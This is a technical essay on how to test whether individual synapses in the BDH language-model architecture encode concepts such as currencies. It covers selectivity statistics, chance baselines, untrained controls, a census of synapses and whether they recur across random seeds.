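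Python's built-in names may be the closest parallel to currencies. "Print" nearly always refers to the print function in Python code, so representing the function separately from the word would help the model little. "Dollar" and "yen" are similar, since they rarely mean anything but money. Sentences that use such words in other senses can't provide much evidence, so the test has to be whether the synapse responds when the concept appears in words that weren't used to find it. A synapse found with dollars and euros should also respond to the Danish krone, to "livre sterling" and to a phrase such as "the British currency".

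Ma and colleagues show how often a feature that passes a simple comparison fails this kind of test. They looked for "reasoning features" by comparing reasoning text with ordinary web text, using sparse autoencoders trained on several language models. In each configuration they tabulate, they took the 100 features with the largest difference and inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into the ordinary text. This made between 45% and 90% of the features measurably more active. They tested 248 of the remaining features by having a language model write counterexamples, both ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that didn't, and none of the 248 passed.

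This standard is severe, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and almost any detector has some. Reasoning is also a much vaguer concept than currency. But the procedure is a good way to find rival explanations that the tester hadn't thought of. They could give a language model the sentences that the synapse responds to most strongly, and have it propose what those sentences share and write new ones to test the proposal. The new sentences should then be added to the contrast set for a fresh test, because searching for failures doesn't measure how common they are.

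### Why a synapse can be more selective than its neurons

A synapse grows only when both of its neurons are active for the same token, so it can avoid mistakes that each neuron makes separately. Suppose that neuron i fires wrongly on 2% of tokens, neuron j does too, and their mistakes are independent:

```
0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 = 0.04%
```

Both neurons respond together in the absence of a currency mention one-fiftieth as often as either does alone, but they also miss more currency mentions. If each neuron independently responds to 95% of currency mentions, both respond to only about 90%.

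Assuming independence is likely to understate the error rate in BDH. There, y in one layer helps determine x in the next through the learned weights, so when neuron i fires by mistake it may cause neuron j to fire too. If j fires wrongly on a quarter of the tokens where i does, the pair's error rate is 0.5%, over twelve times higher than under independence. If j always follows i, the synapse is no more selective than i alone. Two neurons that both respond to numbers would also share mistakes, because the same texts would wrongly activate both.

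A synapse also remembers its mistakes. Without decay, one false event raises its value for the rest of the text. The chance of at least one such event in T tokens, with an error rate of p per token, is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^T
1 − 0.9996^500 = 0.18
```

A synapse that is wrong on 0.04% of tokens therefore has an 18% chance of carrying a false event after 500 tokens, which is about a paragraph in a model that reads bytes. The final column below uses 2,048 bytes, the length of the translation model's training stretches.

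| Error rate per token | After 100 tokens | After 500 tokens | After 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, 2% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Pair with partly shared errors, 0.5% | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Pair with independent errors, 0.04% | 3.9% | 18% | 56% |

Decay reduces the effect of false events. If the state shrinks by 1% per token, a write falls to half its size after 69 tokens. Counting only false events that still have at least half their original size reduces the 18% to 2.7%. But true mentions fade at the same rate, so decay also shortens the time for which the synapse records that the text is about currencies. False events may also be smaller than true ones, because the product of two weak activities is even weaker. If so, a threshold would remove many of them. These calculations treat every event as equally strong, so only recorded values can show how serious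 the problem is.

The procedure therefore starts each text with an empty memory. A second run with several unrelated paragraphs before each test sentence would show how well the synapse works in the middle of a document.

### Comparing the synapse with simpler signals

Without decay or rotation, σ(i,j) is the running total of y(i)·x(j). If this total separates currency texts from others, the separation could come from neuron i, from neuron j, from multiplying the two, or from adding up the products over time. Each comparison below leaves out part of the calculation.

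| Signal | How to calculate it | Conclusion if it does as well as the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron i alone | Add up y(i) over the text | Neuron i already detects currencies |
| Neuron j alone | Add up x(j) over the text | Neuron j already detects currencies |
| Product at the current token | Take y(i)·x(j) without adding up | The pair detects currencies, and the memory doesn't improve detection |
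| Linear probe | Train a weighted sum of all neurons | The synapse captures nearly everything a simple detector can find |

The sums for single neurons must use the same texts and the same decay as the synapse. Comparing a neuron's activity at the last token with a synapse's accumulated value would favor the synapse, because the neuron may have fired at "pound" and stopped firing by the end of the sentence. The product at the current token may also have dropped by then, so its score should be its largest value within the sentence.

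An example with 100-byte sentences shows how large the difference could be. It uses the error rates above and scores each sentence only by whether the signal appeared at all. For a yes-or-no score of this kind, with ties counting as half:

```
AUC = ( 1 + share of currency sentences detected − share of others detected ) / 2

One neuron:                 ( 1 + 0.993 − 0.867 ) / 2 = 0.56
Pair, independent errors:   ( 1 + 0.906 − 0.039 ) / 2 = 0.93
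Pair, partly shared errors: ( 1 + 0.941 − 0.394 ) / 2 = 0.77
```

The neuron detects nearly every currency sentence, but it also fires somewhere in most of the others. The pair does much better if the errors are independent, but loses about two-fifths of that advantage if a quarter of neuron i's errors coincide with neuron j's. A real neuron would probably score above 0.56, because it can fire more strongly for currencies than it does by mistake, so the comparison has to use measured activity. It should also use the difference in AUC on the same sentences, with an interval from resampling them, because two separate intervals can overlap even when one signal is consistently better.

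The tester should also search the whole model, not just i and j, for the neuron that best detects currency. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made a similar check in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where they tested whether a sparse autoencoder feature that responded to Arabic script was just a copy of a neuron. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature's across about 40 million examples responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic a small part of it, so the feature had isolated something that no single neuron did. Nobody has published this comparison for the currency synapse.

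A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a weight for every neuron from labelled examples, so it estimates how much information about the concept is available at that layer. The tester trains it on the search half and scores it on the test half. If the probe fails, the model may not represent the concept there, or the labels may be wrong. If the probe reaches 0.99 and the synapse 0.95, most of the information is available from the synapse's value alone.

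The test should not require a synapse to outperform the probe, because probes succeed very easily. In OpenCoder-1.5B, Wilam found that probes separated constructs from bare keywords with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at every trained stage examined. Even on an untrained version with random weights, a probe reading the hidden units reached 80%. Wu and colleagues likewise found that probes detected concepts better than single sparse-autoencoder features did. On the same benchmark, however, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a score of about 0.94 for a labelled probe and almost the same for its own single regions, so one well-chosen unit can sometimes nearly match a probe.

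### From selective to monosemantic

A synapse can pass all these tests and still respond mostly to other things, because most concepts are rare. Suppose that a synapse responds to 95% of texts that mention a currency and 5% of texts that don't, and that 1% of texts mention one. In 10,000 texts:

```
Correct alarms:   100 × 0.95 =  95
False alarms:   9,900 × 0.05 = 495
Share correct:   95 / (95 + 495) = 16%
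```

In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of text, 95% of the same synapse's alarms would have been correct. The difference comes only from the mix of texts. For 90% of its alarms to be correct on natural text, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Contrast sentences can show that a synapse is selective, but calling it monosemantic requires a large sample of ordinary text in which currencies appear at their natural frequency.

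Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature shows that such precision is possible. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so the feature is over 3,000 times as likely to be active on an Arabic token as on any other, compared with 19 times for the synapse in the example. The feature also misses some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature is active instead. Such misses are compatible with monosemanticity. A currency synapse that doesn't respond to the yen might likewise have a counterpart that does.

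AUC is a poor measure for this part of the test. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels or by adding wrong ones. A reliable measure should give a lower score when the labels no longer fit the unit. AUC and the difference in average activity failed at least one check, while correlation, the F1 score and three others passed. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of concept texts detected.

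For example, if a synapse responds perfectly to currencies, and 50 of the 100 currency texts in a set of 10,000 lose their label, half of the synapse's responses appear to be wrong. F1 drops from 1 to 0.67, but AUC only drops from 1 to 0.997, because the mislabelled texts are only 50 of the 9,950 texts without the label. For the same reason, AUC on natural text would barely drop if the synapse also responded to a second rare concept. A tester can use AUC for balanced contrast sets and F1 or correlation for natural text.

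Theory also gives a reason to doubt that sparse activity alone produces monosemantic units. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time and found that neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three tokens in the remaining situations, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If it fires in two situations, the model assigns equal probability to two tokens in every situation, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

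BDH has far more synapses than neurons, so a concept could have its own synapse even if it doesn't have its own neuron. But BDH learns by predicting the next token, and that objective doesn't reward a synapse for having only one meaning.

The texts that activate a synapse most strongly are not enough to show that it has only one meaning. Bricken and colleagues note that many neurons with several meanings appear to have just one when researchers look only at their strongest examples. They therefore divided the range from zero to maximum activity into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. For the Arabic feature, the share of active tokens in Arabic script rose from 25% at the weakest activity to 98% at the strongest.

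A tester can do the same with a synapse by sampling texts from every part of its range, hiding the values, and asking someone to label which texts mention a currency. Here is how the synapse with 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones might look, with invented values:

| Synapse score | Typical value | Texts | Texts mentioning a currency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 60 | 57 | 95% |
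| Medium | 4 | 130 | 28 | 22% |
| Weak | 1 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Zero | 0 | 9,410 | 5 | 0.05% |

Most of the texts this synapse responds to (84%) have nothing to do with currencies, although someone who read only the top 20 would probably see nothing but currencies. Weak responses matter less than strong ones, because the model's read-out multiplies by the synapse's value. But even if each text is weighted by the synapse's typical value on it, currency texts account for only 692 of 1,520 units, or 46%, so more than half of what the synapse stores comes from texts that mention no currency.

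## Counting how many synapses are concept-selective

A currency synapse could pass every test and still be one of only a few concept-selective synapses. Pathway's claim is about synapses in general, so testing it also requires counting how many are concept-selective, and the result depends heavily on how "common" is defined.

### Four meanings of "common"

Suppose that, of the 151 million synapses in one head of the translation model at one layer, 30 million change at some point while the model reads a large sample of text. Suppose also that a test on 200 concepts finds 150,000 selective synapses, which cover 40 of the concepts. These numbers are invented, but they show how far apart the possible answers are.

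| Meaning of "common" | Result | Claim that a high figure would support |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all synapses | 150,000 of 151 million, or 0.1% | A synapse picked at random probably stands for a concept |
| Share of synapses that are ever active | 150,000 of 30 million, or 0.5% | A synapse that does anything probably stands for a concept |
| Share of the state's activity | 6%, if selective synapses are 12 times as busy as the average active one | Much of what the model stores is readable |
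| Share of listed concepts with at least one synapse | 40 of 200, or 20% | Someone who wants to track a concept can probably find a synapse for it |

Pathway's statement that individual synapses encode concepts requires a high share of synapses, or at least of the active ones, to be selective. Its suggestion that users could monitor synapses requires only good coverage of the concepts they care about. If each of the 200 concepts had exactly one selective synapse, coverage would be 100%, even though only one synapse in 755,000 would be selective.

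The count could also be high mostly because of language. The translation model reads four languages, and the language of a text affects almost every word, so half the active synapses might be selective for French or Spanish. The state would then be quite readable but of little use for telling whether a text is about currencies. A census should therefore report both how many synapses are selective and which concepts they stand for.

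The share of active synapses depends on how much text the model reads, because a synapse that is silent for a thousand sentences may change in the next one. The tester should fix the text sample in advance and state the smallest change that counts. Activity is easier to define. A synapse's activity is the sum of everything written to it, and the total for one token doesn't require the full matrix:

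```
Σ over i, j of  y(i) · x(j)  =  ( sum of all y ) × ( sum of all x )
```

### How many synapses would pass by chance

Any count also has to be compared with the total number of synapses, which depends on the model and on whether pairs of neurons from different heads are included. Kosowski and colleagues give the dimensions of both models discussed below.

| | 25-million-parameter model | Translation model |
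|---|---|---|
| Neurons per head | 8,192 | 12,288 |
| Pairs within one head, at one layer | 67 million (2²⁶) | 151 million |
| Pairs within heads, 4 heads and 8 layers | 2.1 billion | 4.8 billion |
| All pairs, 8 layers | 8.6 billion | 19.3 billion |

With so many candidates, some will separate any two groups of sentences by luck. Suppose that a tester compares 50 currency sentences with 50 others, as in the original test, and that a synapse has nothing to do with the difference between them. Its U value will average 1,250 out of 2,500. The standard deviation and the chance of reaching an AUC of 0.7 are:

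```
standard deviation = √( 50 × 50 × 101 / 12 ) = 145
AUC 0.7 means U = 1,750, so z = ( 1,750 − 1,250 ) / 145 = 3.45
one-sided p = 0.00028
0.00028 × 67 million = about 19,000 synapses
```

The number falls very quickly as the threshold rises.

| AUC threshold | Chance for one unrelated synapse | Expected among 67 million | Expected among 151 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.00028 | 19,000 | 43,000 |
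| 0.8 | 0.0000001 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

These figures are more likely to be too high than too low. The normal approximation exaggerates the probability of extreme results, and many synapses are zero in most sentences. A synapse that is above zero in only 15 of the 100 sentences can't reach an AUC of 0.7 even if all 15 are about currencies, because the ties among the other 85 sentences limit it to 0.65.

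The currency synapse's AUC of 0.947 is well beyond the range where luck is a plausible explanation. Suppose, pessimistically, that Kosowski and colleagues had picked the synapse using the same 100 sentences they tested it on. Multiplying the reported p value by the number of candidates gives an upper limit on the chance that any unrelated synapse would do so well:

```
10⁻¹⁴ × 151 million  = 0.0000015
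10⁻¹⁴ × 19.3 billion = 0.0002
```

The result remains significant even when corrected as if every pair in every layer had been searched. This correction is also valid when synapses are correlated, as they are in BDH.

More synapses pass by chance when the threshold is lenient. At an AUC of 0.7, every concept on the list would appear to have thousands of selective synapses, so coverage would be 100% in any model. Testing the candidates again on new sentences would remove most of these. Of the 43,000 synapses that pass by chance in one head of the translation model, about 12 would pass 0.7 a second time. The single-synapse test's stricter criterion, a confidence interval entirely above 0.8, requires an observed AUC of nearly 0.9 and leaves almost none.

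### Counting the same signal many times

A synapse's value comes entirely from the activity of its neurons, so a few selective neurons can make a great many synapses look selective. Suppose that 40 neurons in y and 40 neurons in x all fire on currency words and rarely at other times. Every pairing of the two groups produces a synapse that grows on currency words:

```
40 × 40 = 1,600 synapses, from 80 neurons
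```

Reporting 1,600 currency synapses would mean counting the same event 1,600 times. The total could be even larger, because x carries over from one layer to the next and each layer has its own state. If the same neurons also fire in y at several layers, the 1,600 pairs reappear in each of those layers.

A synapse can be concept-selective even if only one of the two neurons it connects is selective. Kosowski and colleagues found that a few neurons in the translation model's state have far more connections than the rest. If 600 neurons in x are active in nearly every sentence, then 40 currency neurons in y would produce 24,000 synapses that respond to currencies, even though the neurons in x aren't selective.

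There are several reasonable ways to count the block of 1,600, and they give very different answers.

| What the tester counts | Result for the 40 × 40 block |
|---|---|
| Every synapse that passes | 1,600 |
| Synapses that share no neuron with another counted synapse | 40 |
| Groups of synapses that rise and fall together | 1 |
| Synapses that separate the texts better than either neuron alone | 0, if each neuron already detects currencies equally well |

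The best remedy for repetition is to count groups of synapses rather than individual synapses. The tester can calculate how strongly the synapses' values correlate across texts and group those whose correlation exceeds a fixed threshold. In the simplest case, where the 40 neurons on each side always fire together, the whole block is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, so it contains one pattern however many entries it has.

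If a synapse is more selective for a concept than both of the neurons it connects, it provides information that a list of neurons would miss. With thousands of candidates, some will be slightly more selective than their neurons by luck, so the advantage has to reach a size fixed in advance and hold on new texts. A full report would give the raw count of selective synapses, the number of groups, and the number of groups containing at least one synapse that is more selective than both its neurons.

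### Running the census

1. Fix the list of concepts before examining the model. The tester could draw 200 terms at random from a subject index of parliamentary documents, with equal numbers of frequent, moderately frequent and rare ones. If the tester picks concepts that seem likely to work, the share that have a synapse will say little about other concepts.
2. Run the model once on all the texts and record the activity of its neurons. The value of any synapse can then be rebuilt from the records.
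3. Draw two samples of synapses, one in which every synapse is equally likely and one in proportion to activity.
4. Test each sampled synapse against every concept on one half of the texts, keep its best match, and test that match on the other half with hard contrast sentences.
5. For coverage, search the whole matrix for each concept's best synapse on the first half and test only that synapse on the second.
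6. Repeat everything with shuffled labels and with an untrained network.

Equal sampling estimates the share of all synapses that are selective. If the true share is 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 should contain about 100 selective synapses, and the estimate will usually fall between 0.08% and 0.12%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because sampled synapses share neurons, with each of the head's 12,288 neurons appearing in about eight of them on each side. Finding no selective synapses in a sample of only 10,000 would still be compatible with a share of up to 0.03%, or about 45,000 synapses in that head.

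For the sample weighted by activity, the tester picks a token in proportion to its total write, then a neuron i in proportion to y(i) and a neuron j in proportion to x(j). This draws each synapse in proportion to how much the model writes to it. The share of this sample that passes therefore estimates how much of the state's activity goes to selective synapses.

Testing each synapse against 200 concepts gives it 200 chances to match one by luck. At an AUC threshold of 0.7, about 5.5% of synapses with no real selectivity would match at least one concept, so the second half of the texts is needed to confirm matches.

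Shuffling the labels measures how many synapses still pass by chance. The tester randomly reassigns which texts count as being about currencies, keeping the sentences of each speech together, and repeats the whole search. Because synapses that share neurons pass or fail together, one shuffle may produce almost no passes and the next several thousand. The tester therefore has to compare the real count with the range of counts from perhaps 100 shuffles, not just their average.

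### Why an untrained network is a necessary baseline

Shuffling the labels can reveal selectivity that arises by chance, but it can't show whether selectivity comes from training. Currency sentences contain particular letters, and even a network with random weights responds differently to different letters. Some of its synapses might therefore separate the two groups of sentences without any training.

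This has happened with other methods. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with randomised weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of what activated the feature, then used that explanation to judge whether markers in new examples were on the right tokens.

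Trained and random models scored similarly in many settings, particularly among the larger models. A control that gave each token a new random input vector at every occurrence scored close to chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure. But it couldn't reliably distinguish learned features from those that any network would produce given the same text.

Heap and colleagues did separate trained models from random ones with a simple additional measure of how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract, whereas in random models they still responded to only one token or a few. A count of concept-selective synapses should include a similar measure, such as the number of different currency words that make each currency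 synapse jump.

Nobody has published this comparison for BDH, but it might show a clearer gap between trained and random networks than the Pythia models did. BDH reads bytes, so a random version would have to combine several letters to respond to "pound". Size may also matter, since Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues found one in a one-layer transformer.

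An untrained BDH would not be a fair baseline as it stands, because it is not sparse. Random weights produce positive and negative inputs about equally often, so roughly half the neurons in x would be active instead of 5%. Its synapses would change constantly and probably be less selective for that reason alone. For a fairer baseline, the tester could raise the activation threshold until the random network was as sparse as the trained one. The tester could also randomise the trained weights while keeping the mean and variance of each matrix, as Heap and colleagues did in two of their versions.

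In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the sparse autoencoders used to find features, rather than the language model. They trained the autoencoders mainly on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, but fixed some of each autoencoder's weights at random values or kept them close to those values. The table compares the scores they highlight for these autoencoders with those for fully trained ones.

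| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activity reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's output through features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If an autoencoder can score this well without freely choosing its features, a high score is weak evidence that it found the features the language model uses. The result doesn't mean that random features are nearly as good as learned ones, because the version that had to stay close to its random starting point could still move a considerable distance, and the rest of the autoencoder trained normally in all versions.

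Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four designs reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. This failure doesn't apply directly to BDH, which needs no autoencoder. But it suggests including rare concepts in the list, because a count limited to frequent concepts could miss similarly poor coverage of rare ones.

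Suppose 0.5% of active synapses pass the selectivity test in the trained model, 0.3% pass in a random network with the same sparsity, and 0.01% pass with shuffled labels. Chance would explain almost none of the selectivity, but more than half of it would have appeared without training.

### Evidence from neurons in other language models

There is no published count of concept-selective synapses in BDH. The closest evidence on how common they might be comes from neurons in transformers, meaning the hidden units of the MLP blocks, which process each token separately between attention steps.

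Until recently, most researchers thought that these neurons usually respond to more than one concept. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) summarises some of the evidence. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model each responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found that many neurons in Pythia models responded to several concepts, although small combinations of neurons could pick out concepts cleanly.

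Two projects from 2023 reported even more pessimistic figures. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, quotes both figures in an October 2026 essay that argues for the opposite view.

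In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates how many jobs neurons have in the language model Qwen3-32B. The unit is the "pole", either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and notes that the figures depend on how much weak activity counts and on what qualifies as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

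The models, the tools and the standard all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the increase doesn't measure how much models have improved. "One main job, often with small related offshoots" is an easier standard to meet than responding to only one concept. By the definitions used here for synapses, many of these neurons would be selective but not monosemantic.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which neurons drove each neuron and which used its output, and grouped its activity by function. Most neurons had a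 single or dominant function, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test, like comparing a currency synapse's response to sentences about money and sentences about the weather. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulations undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

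Two other papers give similar evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, but it could still have different meanings on different occasions. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about who wrote the Gospel of John.

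The strongest challenge so far concerns sparsity. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number grew from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model Goodfire tested, the share kept under Goodfire's rule rises from about 8% to 18% when the count includes a subnetwork that processes every token.

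In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens among experts before the neurons receive them. BDH has no such sorting step, so it may lack part of what makes expert neurons look selective. The same post says that a test of Cammarata's 90% estimate is still to come.

The count could also depend on the choice of text. In response to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one purpose of interpretability is to explain unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. This is a reason to repeat the BDH census on text other than parliamentary speeches. A synapse that responds only to currencies in Europarl may respond to much else in novels or computer code.

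If BDH's neurons resemble those Goodfire describes, a census will probably find many selective synapses, but most of them may add little to what their neurons already show. If 90% of neurons have one main job, 81% of pairs would join two such neurons. In most of these pairs, the two neurons would have unrelated jobs, such as currencies and past-tense verbs, and would rarely be active together. The most active synapses would tend to join neurons with the same job, and those neurons alone would already identify the concept. The better individual neurons are at identifying concepts, the more the case for concept synapses depends on synapses that do so better than either of their neurons.

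## Testing whether the synapses reappear under other random seeds

A census of one trained model covers only one random seed. If Pathway trained its translation model again from another seed, the new model might have a currency synapse, several partial ones or none. Pathway's claim is about BDH models in general, so whether the synapse reappears matters as much as how selective the original one is.

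### Why neuron numbers don't carry over

If the currency synapse in one model is σ(812, 4071), looking up σ(812, 4071) in a second model would not help us find its counterpart, because a neuron's number is only its place in a list. In a version of BDH with plain damping, we can exchange neurons 812 and 90 by swapping their rows in D_x and D_y and their columns in E. Every sum in the model still has the same terms, so the output is the same for every text, but the currency synapse is now σ(90, 4071).

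The size of a synapse is partly arbitrary too. If we double neuron 812's row in D_y and halve its column in E, y(812) doubles, but E·y and BDH-GPU's output stay the same. Every rebuilt synapse in row 812 is then twice as large. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists reordering and rescaling among the changes that leave a small transformer's behaviour intact. Comparisons between models should therefore use correlations or AUCs, which don't depend on scale, rather than raw synapse values.

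RoPE, the rotation in Pathway's code listing, limits how neurons can be reordered. It pairs each neuron with a neighbour in the list of neurons and rotates each pair at its own speed. Moving a neuron to another place in the list changes its speed, and therefore what the model computes. When Kosowski and colleagues joined two models side by side, they carried over the table of speeds along with the weights.

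In practice this leaves plenty of freedom, because thousands of neurons could play almost the same role. If the 6,144 pairs in one head of the translation model have periods spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 1 to 65,536 tokens, neighbouring pairs differ in speed by only 0.2%. Speed may still matter for some roles. In the experiment with repeated eight-letter strings, the slow neurons' activity fell most once the string was familiar. A tester who finds a currency synapse in several models could check whether neuron j rotates at a similar speed in each.

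### Four grades of stability

"The synapse reappears" can mean at least four things.

| What recurs in each new model | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Some synapse passes the selectivity test for the concept | One model has no currency synapse |
| A synapse rises and falls on the same new texts | One model's synapse misses the yen, another's also responds to budgets |
| A similar share of synapses is selective | The share is 0.5% in one model and 0.05% in another |
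| The same intervention has a similar effect | Removing the synapse harms currency text in only one model |

Two models could meet one of these grades without meeting the next. They could have equal shares of selective synapses that stand for different concepts, or each could have a currency synapse that only one of them uses. Monitoring a model requires only the first grade, since users could repeat the search in every new model. The second matters if researchers want to treat synapses in different models as the same object, for instance to study one closely and apply the findings to the rest. A general statement that BDH stores concepts in individual synapses requires the first and third.

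The first grade needs the same untrained baseline as the census, because a synapse that recurs without training is not something the models learned.

### Matching synapses between models

1. Train several models with identical settings and new seeds, changing both the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. Run every model on the same texts, starting with an empty memory. BDH reads bytes, so the tokens line up exactly.
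3. Split the texts in half. On the first half, correlate the currency synapse in model A with every synapse in model B, and keep the best match.
4. On the second half, measure the correlation for that one pair, and test the matched synapse against the hard contrast sentences.
5. Repeat from B to A. If the best match for A's synapse has a different best match in A, the correspondence is loose.

Step 3 sounds expensive, but ordinary matrix multiplication can do it. Let s(t) be the amount written to A's currency synapse at token t, and let Y and X hold model B's activity, with one row per token. Then a single product covers all the pairs of neurons in a head at one layer:

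```
entry (i,j) of  Yᵀ · diag(s) · X   =   Σ over t of  s(t) · y[t](i) · x[t](j)
```

Two more products, one without s and one with every activity squared, give the means and variances needed to compute the correlations. For a million bytes of text this takes about 10¹⁵ operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. The translation model has 32 such matrices to search.

The best of 151 million matches will always look good, even if only by chance, so the second half of the texts is needed to check it. If values are roughly bell-shaped, the best match among that many unrelated synapses would have a correlation of about 0.5 across 100 texts, but would average zero on new texts. Sparse synapses make the problem worse, because two synapses that are each active on only one text correlate perfectly if it happens to be the same text. The tester should therefore require a minimum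 number of active texts before accepting a match.

A shared concept also creates correlation by itself. Take a set with equal numbers of currency and other texts, and two synapses that each reach the AUC of 0.947 that Kosowski and colleagues reported:

```
difference between group means  =  2.29 standard deviations
variance due to the concept     =  2.29² / 4  =  1.31
correlation                     =  1.31 / ( 1.31 + 1 )  =  0.57
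```

The two synapses would correlate at 0.57 even if they shared only the concept. That would satisfy the first grade of stability but not the second. To show that the response profiles match, the tester has to calculate the correlation separately within the currency texts and within the other texts. If the profiles really match, both synapses would respond strongly to the same currency sentences and respond by mistake to the same unrelated ones.

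Another comparison tests whether the correlation depends on looking at individual neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) matched each neuron both to single neurons in another model and to random mixtures of that model's neurons. The mixtures contain much the same information, so a neuron counts as having a counterpart only if it matches a single neuron clearly better than it matches a mixture. The equivalent for BDH is to mix the columns of Y and X at random before multiplying them. Since mixtures are not sparse, it would also help to measure how often a thousand ordinary synapses, each as active as the currency synapse, have counterparts.

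### What Pathway repeated over five seeds

Kosowski and colleagues studied the learned weights of their five models, each trained from a different seed. In each model, they split D_x·E, the table of learned connections, by its four heads into 16 sub-matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 entries. They expected each sub-matrix to contain a lot of small, bell-shaped noise and a long tail of strong positive connections that would hold most of the useful signal.

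In all five models, exactly 12 of the 16 sub-matrices fitted this pattern. The other four involved a single head on the encoder side, which lacked the positive tail and seemed to carry connections that suppress activity. The same count in five independent runs is good evidence that training reliably produces this overall shape. But Kosowski and colleagues didn't match neurons across the models, so two models could have the same distribution of connection strengths without sharing any neurons. Their closer analysis found clusters of connected neurons and a few heavily connected hubs, but it used only one sub-matrix from one model.

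The currency and country synapses were not part of this experiment.

### How often neurons and features recur in other models

Gurnee and colleagues made the classic measurement for neurons. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, and matched each neuron with the most correlated neuron in each of the other models. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with these matches exceeded the same average for random mixtures of neurons by more than 0.5.

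| Model | Universal neurons |
|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 1.3% (1,253 of 98,304) |
| GPT2-small | 4.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 1.3% |

These percentages are low for models with the same architecture and training data. But the universal neurons are the kind that the BDH claim requires. They are usually silent and occasionally very active, and most have a clear interpretation, such as a particular letter, a preceding comma or medical text. The activity of other neurons tends to follow a bell-shaped distribution. A neuron with a close counterpart in one other model also generally had one in all the others.

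*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 models, found that ablating the universal neurons, which recur across models, significantly increased loss. These neurons therefore also affect the models' output.

A synapse connects two neurons, so it can reappear under another seed only if both neurons do. If BDH's neurons reappeared as rarely as GPT2-medium's, and independently of one another, about one pair in 6,000 would consist of two universal neurons. That would still be about 25,000 synapses in one head of the translation model. A currency synapse picked for its selectivity might well be among them, but nobody has checked.

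Features found by sparse autoencoders recur more often, although the comparison is easier. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, and counted a pair as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) in both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back.

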